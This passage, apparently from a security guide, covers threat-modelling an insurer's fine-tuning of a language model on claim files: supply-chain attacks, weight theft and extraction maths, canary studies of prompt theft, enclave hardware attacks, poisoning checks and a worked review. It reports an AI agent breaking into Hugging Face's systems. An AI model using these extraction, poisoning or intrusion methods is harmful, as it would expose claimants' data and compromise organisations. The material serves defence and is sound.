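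Attackers can also take over a trusted model's name. A model's address on Hugging Face combines an account name and a model name. If the owner deletes the account, somebody else may be able to register the same account name and put a different model at the old address. *Model Namespace Reuse*, published by Palo Alto Networks in 2025, describes how researchers did this and ran their code on Google's and Microsoft's AI platforms, which still offered the old models. Google now scans for abandoned names. A company can protect itself by requesting an exact version of a model, identified by its hash, and keeping its own copy.

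Software packages present a similar risk, because a training program may depend on hundreds of them. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, the most common software for training models. People who installed the test version of PyTorch during a five-day period got the malicious package, which copied files such as the keys they used to sign in to other machines. PyTorch's maintainers renamed the component and reserved the old name. Wired-Gov's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (2026) describes how, three years later, attackers spread the "Shai-Hulud" malware through routine updates to a few popular packages and reached thousands of projects. In spring 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a package that many AI systems use, according to Red Sky Alliance.

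A team can limit the damage from malicious packages by installing only approved versions from an internal store. It can also block the training job's internet access so that a malicious package can't send data out.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a machine check that a model is the one the team approved. After evaluation, a release program computes a hash of each file, including the adapter, configuration and base model, and signs the list of hashes with a private key. The serving machine recomputes the hashes before loading any of the files and stops if any differ. Checking a pickle file after loading it is too late, because loading can run malicious code. The team also has to keep the private key away from the training job, since an intruder who controls the job could otherwise sign a malicious model.

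Such a check on the serving machine would have caught Hadad's swap, but not a faulty model that the team had approved. Software publishers face the same limit with signed build records, which identify the pipeline and code used to produce a package. Security Horror's *PROVENANCE THEATRE* (2026) argues from a compromise of the TanStack packages in May 2026 that "signed is not safe". An attacker who takes over the genuine pipeline can produce a malicious package with an accurate build record. The insurer should therefore control who can change the pipeline as strictly as who can use the signing key.

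### Why stolen weights are worse than query access

A thief who has the weights can query the model without the limits, filters and logs that apply to a clerk using the chat window. If a secret appears in 0.1% of answers, about 2,300 attempts give a 90% chance of seeing it. That would take a clerk 230 working days at ten questions a day, but a thief generating 100 answers a second would need 23 seconds. At that rate, the thief could make 2,300 attempts for each of 50,000 claim files in about 13 days.

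The thief can also use the probability the model assigns to each word to recognise correct answers, and can train the model further, as Li and colleagues did, to recover partly forgotten secrets. The insurer can close a clerk's account but cannot revoke a copied file, so the thief can keep it until somebody publishes a better extraction method.

Adapters are especially easy to steal because they are small. A 530-megabyte adapter, the size of IrregularChat's, would take about four seconds to copy over a one-gigabit connection. A full model with 32 billion weights, at two bytes each, would take nearly nine minutes. An alarm that detects unusually large transfers might catch the theft of the full model but miss the theft of the adapter. The thief also needs the base model to run an adapter. Anyone can download an open-weight base model, but a thief who took an adapter for a provider's secret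 model would need another way to use it.

An attacker with only query access can train an imitation of the model on its answers. The imitation can reveal confidential text only if the original model already revealed it, so imitation is a smaller risk than theft of the weights when the training data is confidential.

### Canaries in two million prompts

A company that uses a hosted model can't normally tell whether somebody at the provider has read its data. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos found a way to check. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services and planted canaries in them, including web links and fake keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. Each canary appeared nowhere else, so anyone who used one must have got it from that prompt.

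The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had broken into at least three providers, none of which knew until researchers told them. The earliest break-in began in mid-July. In the largest break-in, the attackers copied every request the researchers sent during a few short periods in late October. The provider had rejected some of these requests before they reached a model, so the attackers must have been copying traffic as it arrived. They tried some of the copied keys within hours.

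In the other two break-ins, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention, a setting under which the provider promises not to store a prompt after answering it. The setting doesn't stop an intruder from copying the prompt as it arrives.

Dragos also found leaks that required no break-in. On one marketplace, where requests go to the cheapest seller, individuals offered models at low prices and read customers' prompts. A Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They did the same for about two-thirds of the prompts whose senders had asked for no data collection or zero retention.

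OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many providers, announced its response on 22 November. According to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (the individual connections through which providers offer models), in some cases as a precaution. It also notified customers who might be affected and is adapting the canary method for regular use. The research found no breach of OpenRouter itself.

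Several companies have described their own incidents. The table draws on Cornelißen and, for the Chinese developer MiniMax, on *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

| Company | What happened | What outsiders or the company could read |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | A coding agent published a credential | Samples of prompts, mostly from four days in June and July |
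| Phala | An intruder took over a server that lacked the full protections | Requests to one model over 18 days in October and November |
| Novita | A routing fault sent some requests on to MiniMax | The contents of those requests |
| MiniMax | Security software extracted links from requests and opened some | The links and the pages behind them |

Dragos has not named the three breached providers, and Cornelißen points out that nobody has said whether they are the three that OpenRouter removed.

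Dragos tested only prompts. Providers may store training files separately, with different protections, so the study doesn't measure how often attackers steal them. It doesn't give a theft rate for prompts either, since a thief who read a prompt without using its canaries would have gone undetected. The results still matter to the insurer. If its system puts retrieved claim files in prompts, those prompts contain the same confidential text as the training data. And if a provider failed to notice an intruder copying its traffic for months, its customers have reason to ask how it would detect one in its training storage.

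The insurer could adapt the method to training by uploading a file of fake credentials alongside its training data and excluding that file from the training run. Any use of those credentials would suggest that someone had read the storage, because the model would never have been trained on them.

### Training at a provider or in-house

A provider can often protect data better than its customer, as the OWASP AI Exchange notes. It can afford specialists who monitor its systems day and night, and can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. Google fixed the ModeLeak flaws on its own platform, whereas each company with an open Ray cluster had to find and close it. An organisation that trains in-house also has to patch software that its security staff may not know.

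A provider holds many customers' data, so breaking into it can be worth far more to an attacker than breaking into a single customer. Customers can't inspect most of the provider's logs and have to wait for the provider to notice an intruder. The provider may also change its rules for handling their data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that a policy change in June 2026 allowed Anthropic to retain customers' data from its Fable model to check for misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI say that by default they don't train on data from customers with certain business contracts, but some large companies have still restricted their employees' use of the models.

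The insurer keeps its claim files even if it sends copies to a provider, so the choice between using a provider and training in-house depends on how much each adds to the insurer's existing risk. People often compare the two organisations' security instead. Suppose the insurer has a 3% chance each year of a breach that exposes the files, and the provider has a 1% chance. Using the provider raises the total to 1 − 0.97 × 0.99, or about 4%, even though the provider is safer. If a hastily built training store would raise the insurer's own risk to 5%, the provider is still the better choice. If the insurer can train on machines that are as well protected as the claims system, in-house training may add almost no risk.

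In *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, Dragos recommends that most teams self-host only their most sensitive work. The cheapest complete machine listed costs $6,950, so staff time is likely to be the larger expense. For other work, the article suggests buying access directly from the company that runs the model, because every intermediary can read the entire prompt and answer.

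### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it, which ordinary encryption of files can't do. The processor encrypts the memory used by a chosen program, so that other programs on the machine, and even its administrator, can't read it. The customer verifies this through attestation:

1. The processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded into the protected area.
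2. It signs the hash with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of software it has reviewed.
4. If they match, the customer sends the key that decrypts the training data.

The insurer could then train at a provider whose staff have no ordinary means of reading the claim files. It would still have to trust the manufacturer and the software inside the protected area. Attestation can confirm which version of a program a machine is running, but not that the program is free of security flaws. In November 2026, an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, a widely used program for running models, on a server belonging to the company NEAR AI. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) states that the intruder could have seen users' requests on that server, including those in the company's confidential mode. NEAR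 AI fixed the flaw and replaced the affected credentials.

Attackers with physical access to the server can also target the connection between its processor and memory. *Battering RAM* (2025) describes a device, built for about $50, that sits between the processor and an older type of memory and gets around the protection of Intel's and AMD's chips. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes a device for newer memory that cost less than $1,000 and records encrypted data on its way to the memory. Because identical data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, the researchers could work out secret keys, including some used for attestation. Those keys would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. Intel and AMD say that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

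A remote intruder can't fit such a device, but a provider's employee might. The customer therefore still depends on the provider to control access to its buildings, although a main reason for using confidential computing is to avoid having to trust the provider. Confidential computing still helps against curious administrators and intruders who have taken over another part of the machine. It doesn't affect what the model memorises or what it reveals to a clerk after training.

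### When an AI system carries out the break-in

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for core parts of intrusions into several Mexican government bodies, according to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*. In July 2026, an AI agent belonging to a leading laboratory broke into Hugging Face's systems and moved between them, according to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). *Modal Labs, Hugging Face и куча украденных ключей* (Antipov, 2026) traces this intrusion to a test by OpenAI. By contrast, one of the attackers in the Dragos study used an AI hacking tool only to check that stolen keys still worked, according to The Hacker News.

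A few cases aren't enough to estimate the probability that an attacker will break into the insurer's pipeline, but they weaken a common reason for rating an attack as unlikely, which is that few people have the skill or time to carry it out. Unit 42's route through Vertex AI required experts to work through several unfamiliar systems in turn. If an AI model can do much of that work, many more people can try. If the insurer had expected two serious attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a year would be about 10%. With 20 attempts, it would be about 64%, or about 40% if monitoring stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. These figures treat the attempts as independent, which exaggerates the increase, because different attackers will often look for the same flaws.

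The insurer should raise its estimates most for intrusions that take several technical steps, such as getting from an exposed notebook to the training store and then to the weights. It has less reason to change its estimates for the curious clerk and the dishonest repair shop, because neither ever needed much skill. It should also install security updates faster, since attackers may need less time to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack.

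Defenders can use the same tools. Hadad used a language model to search Google's code for the upload flaw, and says analysis that once took days is now much faster. The insurer could have an AI agent attack a copy of its pipeline that contains only made-up claims and has the normal monitoring switched on. This would expose weaknesses and test whether the insurer's staff notice the intruder.

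## Who should carry out the review, when and how, with a worked example

No one person at an insurer is likely to understand a whole fine-tuning project. The data scientists know what the model learns to predict, the security team knows who can open the training store, the privacy officer knows what the company may do with claimants' data, and the head of claims knows which mistakes would cost the most. Organisations disagree about which of them should be able to stop a release and how early they should get involved.

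### A security veto or a joint review

The case for letting the security team block a release is that its members are used to thinking about attackers and gain nothing from an early launch. Without that power, they may hear about a project too late to change it. NetSPI's *How to Navigate the Stiff-Arm When Protecting Your Generative AI Initiatives* says that many companies keep security staff at a distance from data science, perhaps because they see security as the "department of no". NetSPI sells security tests, so it has a commercial interest in the matter.

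There is also slight evidence that security staff worry about the right things. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a background in security tended to be more concerned about attacks on machine learning. It found no detectable link between concern and a background in machine learning, but could easily have missed one, because the sample was small and ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning.

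However, a security team may not know how to attack a model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) compares ordinary red teams, which attack computer systems to find their weaknesses, with red teams that do the same for AI. It cites a review of published work in which ordinary red teams covered more stages of an attack than AI red teams, but no paper described an ordinary red team exploiting an AI component. It recommends adding AI specialists to ordinary red teams and having AI red teams test the surrounding software too.

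A joint review also includes the people affected by the result. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that an organisation doesn't have to fix every risk its testers find. Somebody therefore has to decide which risks to accept, and a security engineer can't judge alone what a faster settlement letter is worth. FS-ISAC would give one of the vetoes to data stewards, people in each business line who can approve, pause or refuse the use of a dataset.

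In a joint review, everyone may assume that somebody else has checked. Office politics can also weaken the review. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, and concluded that organisational resistance and inertia made the testing less effective. Their interviewees mostly looked for harmful content, not leaks of confidential data, but a manager with a launch date has the same reasons to resist either kind of finding.

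Surveys show that practice has changed since 2020, but they do not show who is now in charge. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reported interviews with 28 organisations, most in fields such as finance, health care and security. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems. Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem, and one security analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" compared with phishing.

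By the summer of 2025, security teams led the protection of AI in 53% of organisations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), which reports a Google-funded survey of 300 IT and security professionals. Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence* adds that decisions about deploying AI were spread over AI teams, IT departments and mixed groups. In another survey, however, chief information officers led AI security in 29% of companies, chief data officers in 17% and infrastructure teams in 15%, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *State of AI Security Report*. The report behind those figures, on the website of the security company Proofpoint, explains that no single security tool or team covers AI because it runs through every part of a company's systems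 at once. The two surveys may have asked different questions, and security professionals may be inclined to name their own department.

The first survey suggests that a security team working alone would neglect data poisoning. Asked for their main concern, 52% of respondents chose data exposure and only 10% chose data poisoning. The Cloud Security Alliance concludes that many organisations treat AI security as an extension of their existing privacy work. A team with that approach would probably protect the insurer's training store well but never check who wrote the invoices in it.

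A joint review with separate, named vetoes avoids most of these problems. A data steward can refuse a dataset, the security team can block a release that fails a written criterion, and the head of the business accepts any remaining risk in writing. The criteria must be written before training starts. Otherwise, the security team can invent an objection on the last day, or the data scientists can argue that a bad result is unimportant.

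### One check or several

The argument for a single check before release is that only the finished model can be tested. Reviewing every trial model also wastes effort, because many never reach users, and a reviewer who joins at the end has no earlier decisions of their own to defend.

But by then the company has already copied the confidential files into a training store, and refusing the release doesn't undo that. Late objections also waste work. If cleaning the data takes five weeks, training one and testing two, the engineers lose an hour when a reviewer objects to the fraud files at the start, but most of the eight weeks when the objection comes at the end. NCSC and CISA say early security work prevents costly redesigns, and NetSPI reports that customers who tested late ran into surprises. NetSPI also says a useful threat-modelling exercise can take only a few hours, so starting early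 doesn't have to be slow.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% included 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that reviewed them once. About a third had no process.

Few of these checks seem to involve attacking the AI systems. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports on a survey of 113 chief information security officers. Two-thirds of their organisations had a separate AI policy, but 71% had never tested their AI systems by attacking them, and 37% said that such tests weren't currently a priority. This is compatible with the World Economic Forum's 64%, because a company can assess a tool by sending its supplier a questionnaire. Both surveys cover AI in general,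 much of which companies buy ready-made, so neither shows how many organisations that fine-tune models on confidential data test those models.

Organisations can combine the two approaches. The people who know the project should start the review when somebody first proposes training, and someone who did not build the model should test it before release.

### A worked example

Suppose an insurer wants to give its 400 claims staff a model that drafts settlement letters and suggests how much to pay. It plans to fine-tune an open-weight model on 200,000 claim files, using an adapter. The company and figures are invented.

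| Step | Owner | Written output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and alternatives | Head of claims | One page with the task, the expected gain, the alternatives and the outcomes nobody would accept |
| 2. Data-flow diagram | Lead data scientist | Diagram with trust boundaries |
| 3. Asset list | Data engineer | Every dataset, checkpoint and log, with an owner and a deletion date |
| 4. Attackers | Security team | What each attacker can see, change and gain |
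| 5. Threats | Security team, with the privacy officer and lead data scientist | Threats kept or dropped, with reasons |
| 6. Tests | A tester who did not build the model | Test plan, release criteria and results for each version |
| 7. Release decision | Head of claims; the security team can block | Signed decision listing the remaining risks |
| 8. New reviews | Security team | List of changes that reopen the review |

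The first five steps, along with the test plan and release criteria, come before training. Staff seem to want the owners and forms. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three threat-modelling methods to a small German firm's system and showed the results to seven of its developers. The developers said they would need clear ownership, templates and a link to their existing ticket system to adopt such a method.

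**Purpose.** The head of claims compares two designs, both of which retrieve the current claim file when an employee needs a letter. In the cheaper design, the adapter learns the house style from 2,000 invented letters, and a trial shows that staff would send 70% of its drafts unchanged. She predicts in writing that training on real files would raise this to 85%. The 400 staff each write about ten letters a day, so the increase would mean 600 more letters a day that need no editing. At five minutes a letter, that would save 50 hours a day, worth $500,000 a year at $40 an hour over 250 working days.

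**Data.** The claims department asks for 212,000 files. The data steward refuses to release 12,000 fraud investigations, which most of the 400 staff may not read. All 400 may open the other 200,000 files, but 30,000 of these have medical reports attached that only 90 injury adjusters may open. The engineers leave those reports out of the training data.

A script then counts how often each claimant's details recur. Most of the 140,000 people in the files have a phone number that appears only once, but 2,000 numbers appear ten times or more, and one woman's appears 23 times, in 14 letters, six invoices and three notes. Since repetition makes a detail much easier to extract from the model, the team removes every phone number and policy number, and the letter software fills them in later. The team can search for these numbers because the claims system has a complete list of them, but it can't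 remove sentences about people's injuries this way because no such list exists.

**Diagram and assets.** Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied a firm whose system reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The diagram of that system had ten processes, seven data stores and 27 data flows, and the insurer's diagram is about the same size. None of the three methods in the study found a threat from the software supply chain, although the firm relied on a supplier's models. The insurer's team therefore adds the base model and the training software to its diagram by hand and discusses each separately.

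The asset list is longer than the engineers expect because they plan four training runs with six saved checkpoints each, which makes 24 adapters. Only one will go into service, so the data engineer has to delete the other 23.

**Attackers and threats.** The security team lists five possible attackers: a curious clerk, a departing engineer, an outside intruder, a repair shop that wants higher payments, and the base model's publisher. The group works through OWASP's decision tree and records its choices.

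| Threat | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk gets medical details from the model | Keep | 310 of the 400 staff may not open medical reports |
| Someone copies the adapter | Keep | A thief could query it without limits or logs |
| A repair shop words its invoices to raise payments | Keep | Shops write part of the files and would profit |
| The base model has hidden behaviour | Keep | Tests may not reveal it |
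| A planted instruction makes the model send files out | Drop | The model can't trigger actions, and the chat window blocks links and images |
| Membership inference | Drop | All 400 staff can already look up who has made a claim, and the fraud files are gone |
| An outsider trains an imitation of the model | Drop | Only staff can query it |

### What the tests show

Before training, the tester and the security team agree what the model must achieve:

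- It gives away none of 300 planted canaries.
- It gives no medical detail to an account that may not open the medical reports.
- Its suggested payments are, on average, within 5% of the insurer's own assessors' figures for each of the 40 largest repair shops.
- It answers no more improper requests than the base model does, allowing for two percentage points of chance variation.

Each canary is an invented claimant with a random clinic reference code. The tester plants some codes only in the model's input files and others in the letters it is trained to write. In the hospital study by Szep and colleagues, the names were in the input files. She signs in as a clerk, gives the claimant's name and accident date, and asks for the code ten times. Then she tries again with the opening lines of the letter.

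Suppose she extracts none of the 300 canaries. If the true extraction rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so she can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of canaries quickly gives the same answer.

The limit applies only to similar secrets and to the attacks she tried. Ten attempts would fail to reveal a code that appears in 1% of answers about 90% of the time. The limit also applies to the canaries as a group. If 100 of them appeared once in the training data, 100 appeared five times and 100 appeared ten times, the limit for each group alone would be about 3%.

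**Real claimants.** The tester also asks about the injuries of 400 real claimants whose medical reports the engineers left out of the training data. Many answers are right by luck, so she compares them with answers about 400 claimants whose files were never in the training data at all. For three people in the first group, the model gives details that nobody could guess, such as which vertebrae a surgeon fused. The engineers trace these details to settlement letters in which an adjuster had quoted the medical reports.

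Three in 400 is 0.75%, or about 225 of the 30,000 files with medical reports. With so few cases, the true number could be between about 50 and 650. The canary test did not detect the problem because the canaries were random codes in forms, which are a different kind of secret from sentences in letters.

The security team blocks the release. The engineers find and remove the letters that quote medical reports, and retrain the model. A second test on 400 other claimants finds no leak, but that only shows the leak rate is probably below 0.75%, the rate the first version had. The tester then automates the questions and runs them for 3,000 claimants. A program compares each answer with the medical reports, and an injury adjuster reads the possible matches. This test finds no leak either, so the leak rate is probably below 0.1%, or about 30 files.

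To check for poisoned files, a person reads a random 1% of the training data. This is 2,000 files, which takes 100 hours at three minutes a file. If 250 of the 200,000 files are poisoned, roughly the number an attack needed to succeed in one set of experiments, the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the reader recognises only one poisoned file in five, the chance of catching any falls to about 39%.

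The third criterion is more useful to the team. Every payment in the training data comes from the assessors' records, not from the shops. After training, the tester compares the model's suggestions with the assessors' figures on 1,000 claims kept out of training, 25 for each of the 40 shops. This comparison would reveal a shop that had shifted its own estimates, but not a shop with a secret phrase that it hadn't used yet.

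### The release decision

The second version meets all the criteria. The team now estimates what could still go wrong in a year.

| Remaining risk | Likelihood | Cost if it happens | Likelihood × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the adapter and extracts claim details | 2% | $3,000,000 | $60,000 |
| An intruder reads the training store | 0.5% | $5,000,000 | $25,000 |
| A repair shop shifts the suggested payments | 10% | $200,000 | $20,000 |
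| A clerk sees a medical detail | 30% | $50,000 | $15,000 |
| Hidden behaviour in the base model causes harm | 0.5% | $2,000,000 | $10,000 |

The order of the risks depends on both likelihood and cost. The clerk is the most likely risk, and the training store would be the most expensive. The store's likelihood is only 0.5% because the team will delete it after two months, which is the cheapest improvement in the review. If the store stayed for the whole year, its likelihood would be 3% and its expected cost $150,000, more than all the other risks combined.

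These likelihoods are guesses, and surveys are of little help in estimating them. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concluded that attacks on machine learning were less common than ordinary security incidents. That somewhat supports ranking theft above hidden behaviour in the base model.

The head of claims then compares the model with her prediction that staff would send 85% of its drafts unchanged. Staff would send 74%. Training on real files has therefore added four points, or 160 letters a day, which is worth about $133,000 a year. The base model is the same in both designs, but the first four risks in the table exist only because the insurer trained on real files. Those risks add up to $120,000, and the remaining $13,000 would hardly pay for testing the model again each year.

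People who hold the three views would read this file differently. On the first view, the insurer should release the model to all 400 staff, since they may read everything left in the training data, and should concentrate on the store, the accounts and the signed adapter. This reasoning is weak because the first version looked just as safe on paper. The engineers had removed the medical reports, and only a test of the model showed that the adjusters' letters still contained parts of them.

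On the second view, the tests worked because they stopped a model that leaked and put a limit on what its replacement might leak. The insurer can release the second version, provided it repeats the tests whenever the model changes.

On the third view, the insurer should use the adapter trained on invented letters and supply the facts through retrieval. The insurer loses the four points, but the weights contain no claimant's details.

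On these figures, the third view is the strongest. The costs and benefits are roughly equal, given that any of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, and the insurer can correct an index far more easily than it can recall a stolen adapter. If the prediction of 85% had been correct, the gain would have been $500,000 a year, and releasing the second version would have been reasonable even if the risks were three times as large as the team thought.

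Whichever of the three views the insurer followed, it would need to keep the fraud files out, delete the training store and the unused checkpoints, check where the base model came from, and treat the logs as confidential. The cheaper design also needs a diagram, an asset list and a list of threats, because its index holds the claim files and a repair shop can still plant text in them.

### If a provider does the training

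The insurer might instead send its files to a provider that fine-tunes a hosted model. The insurer would still choose and clean the data, test the model and decide whether to release it. The provider would run the machines, keep customers isolated from one another and delete what it no longer needs. Both would have to watch for intruders.

Companies have tended to be vague about how they and their providers divide responsibility for security. Some of the organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed expected their provider to take care of it. None of those interviewed named a provider recovering their training data as the attack that would hurt them most. NCSC and CISA want providers to take responsibility for their customers' security and to tell customers about any risk the provider can't reduce. FS-ISAC advises financial firms to require transparency about how vendors use and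 store personal data. Customers can write these requirements into a contract, with deadlines.

| Duty | Term to agree | How the insurer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | The provider deletes the training files within 7 days of the end of the job and the logs within 30, and never trains its own models on either | Deletion records; the files' absence from the insurer's account |
| Checkpoints | The provider deletes every checkpoint except the chosen one within 30 days, including backups | A list that identifies each checkpoint and its deletion date |
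| Access by the provider's staff | Nobody opens the data or the model without the insurer's approval for that occasion | Access logs that the insurer receives automatically |
| Breach notice | The provider reports a suspected intrusion within 24 hours, before it knows whether anything was stolen | Fake credentials stored beside the training files |
| Evidence of controls | An independent auditor examines the service every year, including the training systems | The full audit report, with the faults it found |

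The right to breach notice is of little use if the provider misses the breach, as the breached providers in the Dragos study did, because the deadline for giving notice starts only when the provider notices something. The fake credentials give the insurer a warning that does not depend on the provider. The insurer should also ask for notice of any change to the software or settings that run its model, because such a change can make the insurer's test results out of date.

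Deletion is just as hard to verify from outside. A provider can record that it destroyed a checkpoint, but the insurer can't inspect the backups. Encrypting the files with the insurer's own key helps, because withdrawing the key also makes forgotten copies unreadable. The contract should also cover claimants' requests for erasure. FS-ISAC expects vendors to help firms answer people's requests to see, correct or delete their data, and for a fine-tuned model this may mean paying for another training run.

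A large provider may refuse to change its standard contract for one customer. The security team should then record the missing duty as a remaining risk, with a likelihood and a cost, so that the head of claims has to accept it knowingly. If she won't, the files stay in-house or out of training.

### When to review again

Every reason for dropping a threat is a fact about the system that can change. For example, the insurer dropped the threat of planted instructions that send files out because the model can't trigger actions. If somebody later lets the model email its letters, that threat returns. The security team can therefore copy most of its list of triggers for a new review from the "reason" column of the threat table.

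Other changes affect what the model has memorised:

- **New training data.** This includes the model's own logs, and any new type of document in the claim files.
- **A new base model.** The old test results no longer apply, even if the training data is the same.
- **Different training settings.** Savine (2025), in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found that adapters of higher rank, which have more weights, memorised more, although each further increase mattered less.
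- **A different training method.** *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) contradicts earlier findings on which kinds of fine-tuning are most open to extraction, so the team shouldn't assume that a switch is safe.
- **A compressed or merged copy.** The tester has to test the version that will actually run.

The team should reopen the review when the model's users or purpose change, even if the model stays the same. FS-ISAC warns firms not to assume that a dataset approved for one use is approved for others. If the insurer opened the model to an outside call centre, the list of possible attackers would grow and the permissions would no longer match the model's users. The team should also reopen the review after a break-in, or when researchers publish an attack that works on similar models.

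Few of these changes require all eight steps. If the engineers raise the adapter's rank from 16 to 64, the tester repeats the extraction tests, but the diagram doesn't change. If the insurer offers the model to customers, the group has to restart the review from the model's purpose. Adrian Sanabria, an adviser quoted by IANS, suggests running attack tests automatically on every deployment, as programmers do with tests of their code. The insurer's 3,000 questions about injuries would suit this well, since a program already sends them to the model and the adjuster reads only the possible matches.

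The review also needs an expiry date, because some triggers go unnoticed. For example, employees change departments and keep their access, adjusters start writing a new kind of note, or a supplier updates its software. In the IANS survey, only 23% of organisations periodically rechecked their inventory of AI systems. The insurer could let each release approval expire after 12 months and take the model out of service unless the head of claims signs for it again.
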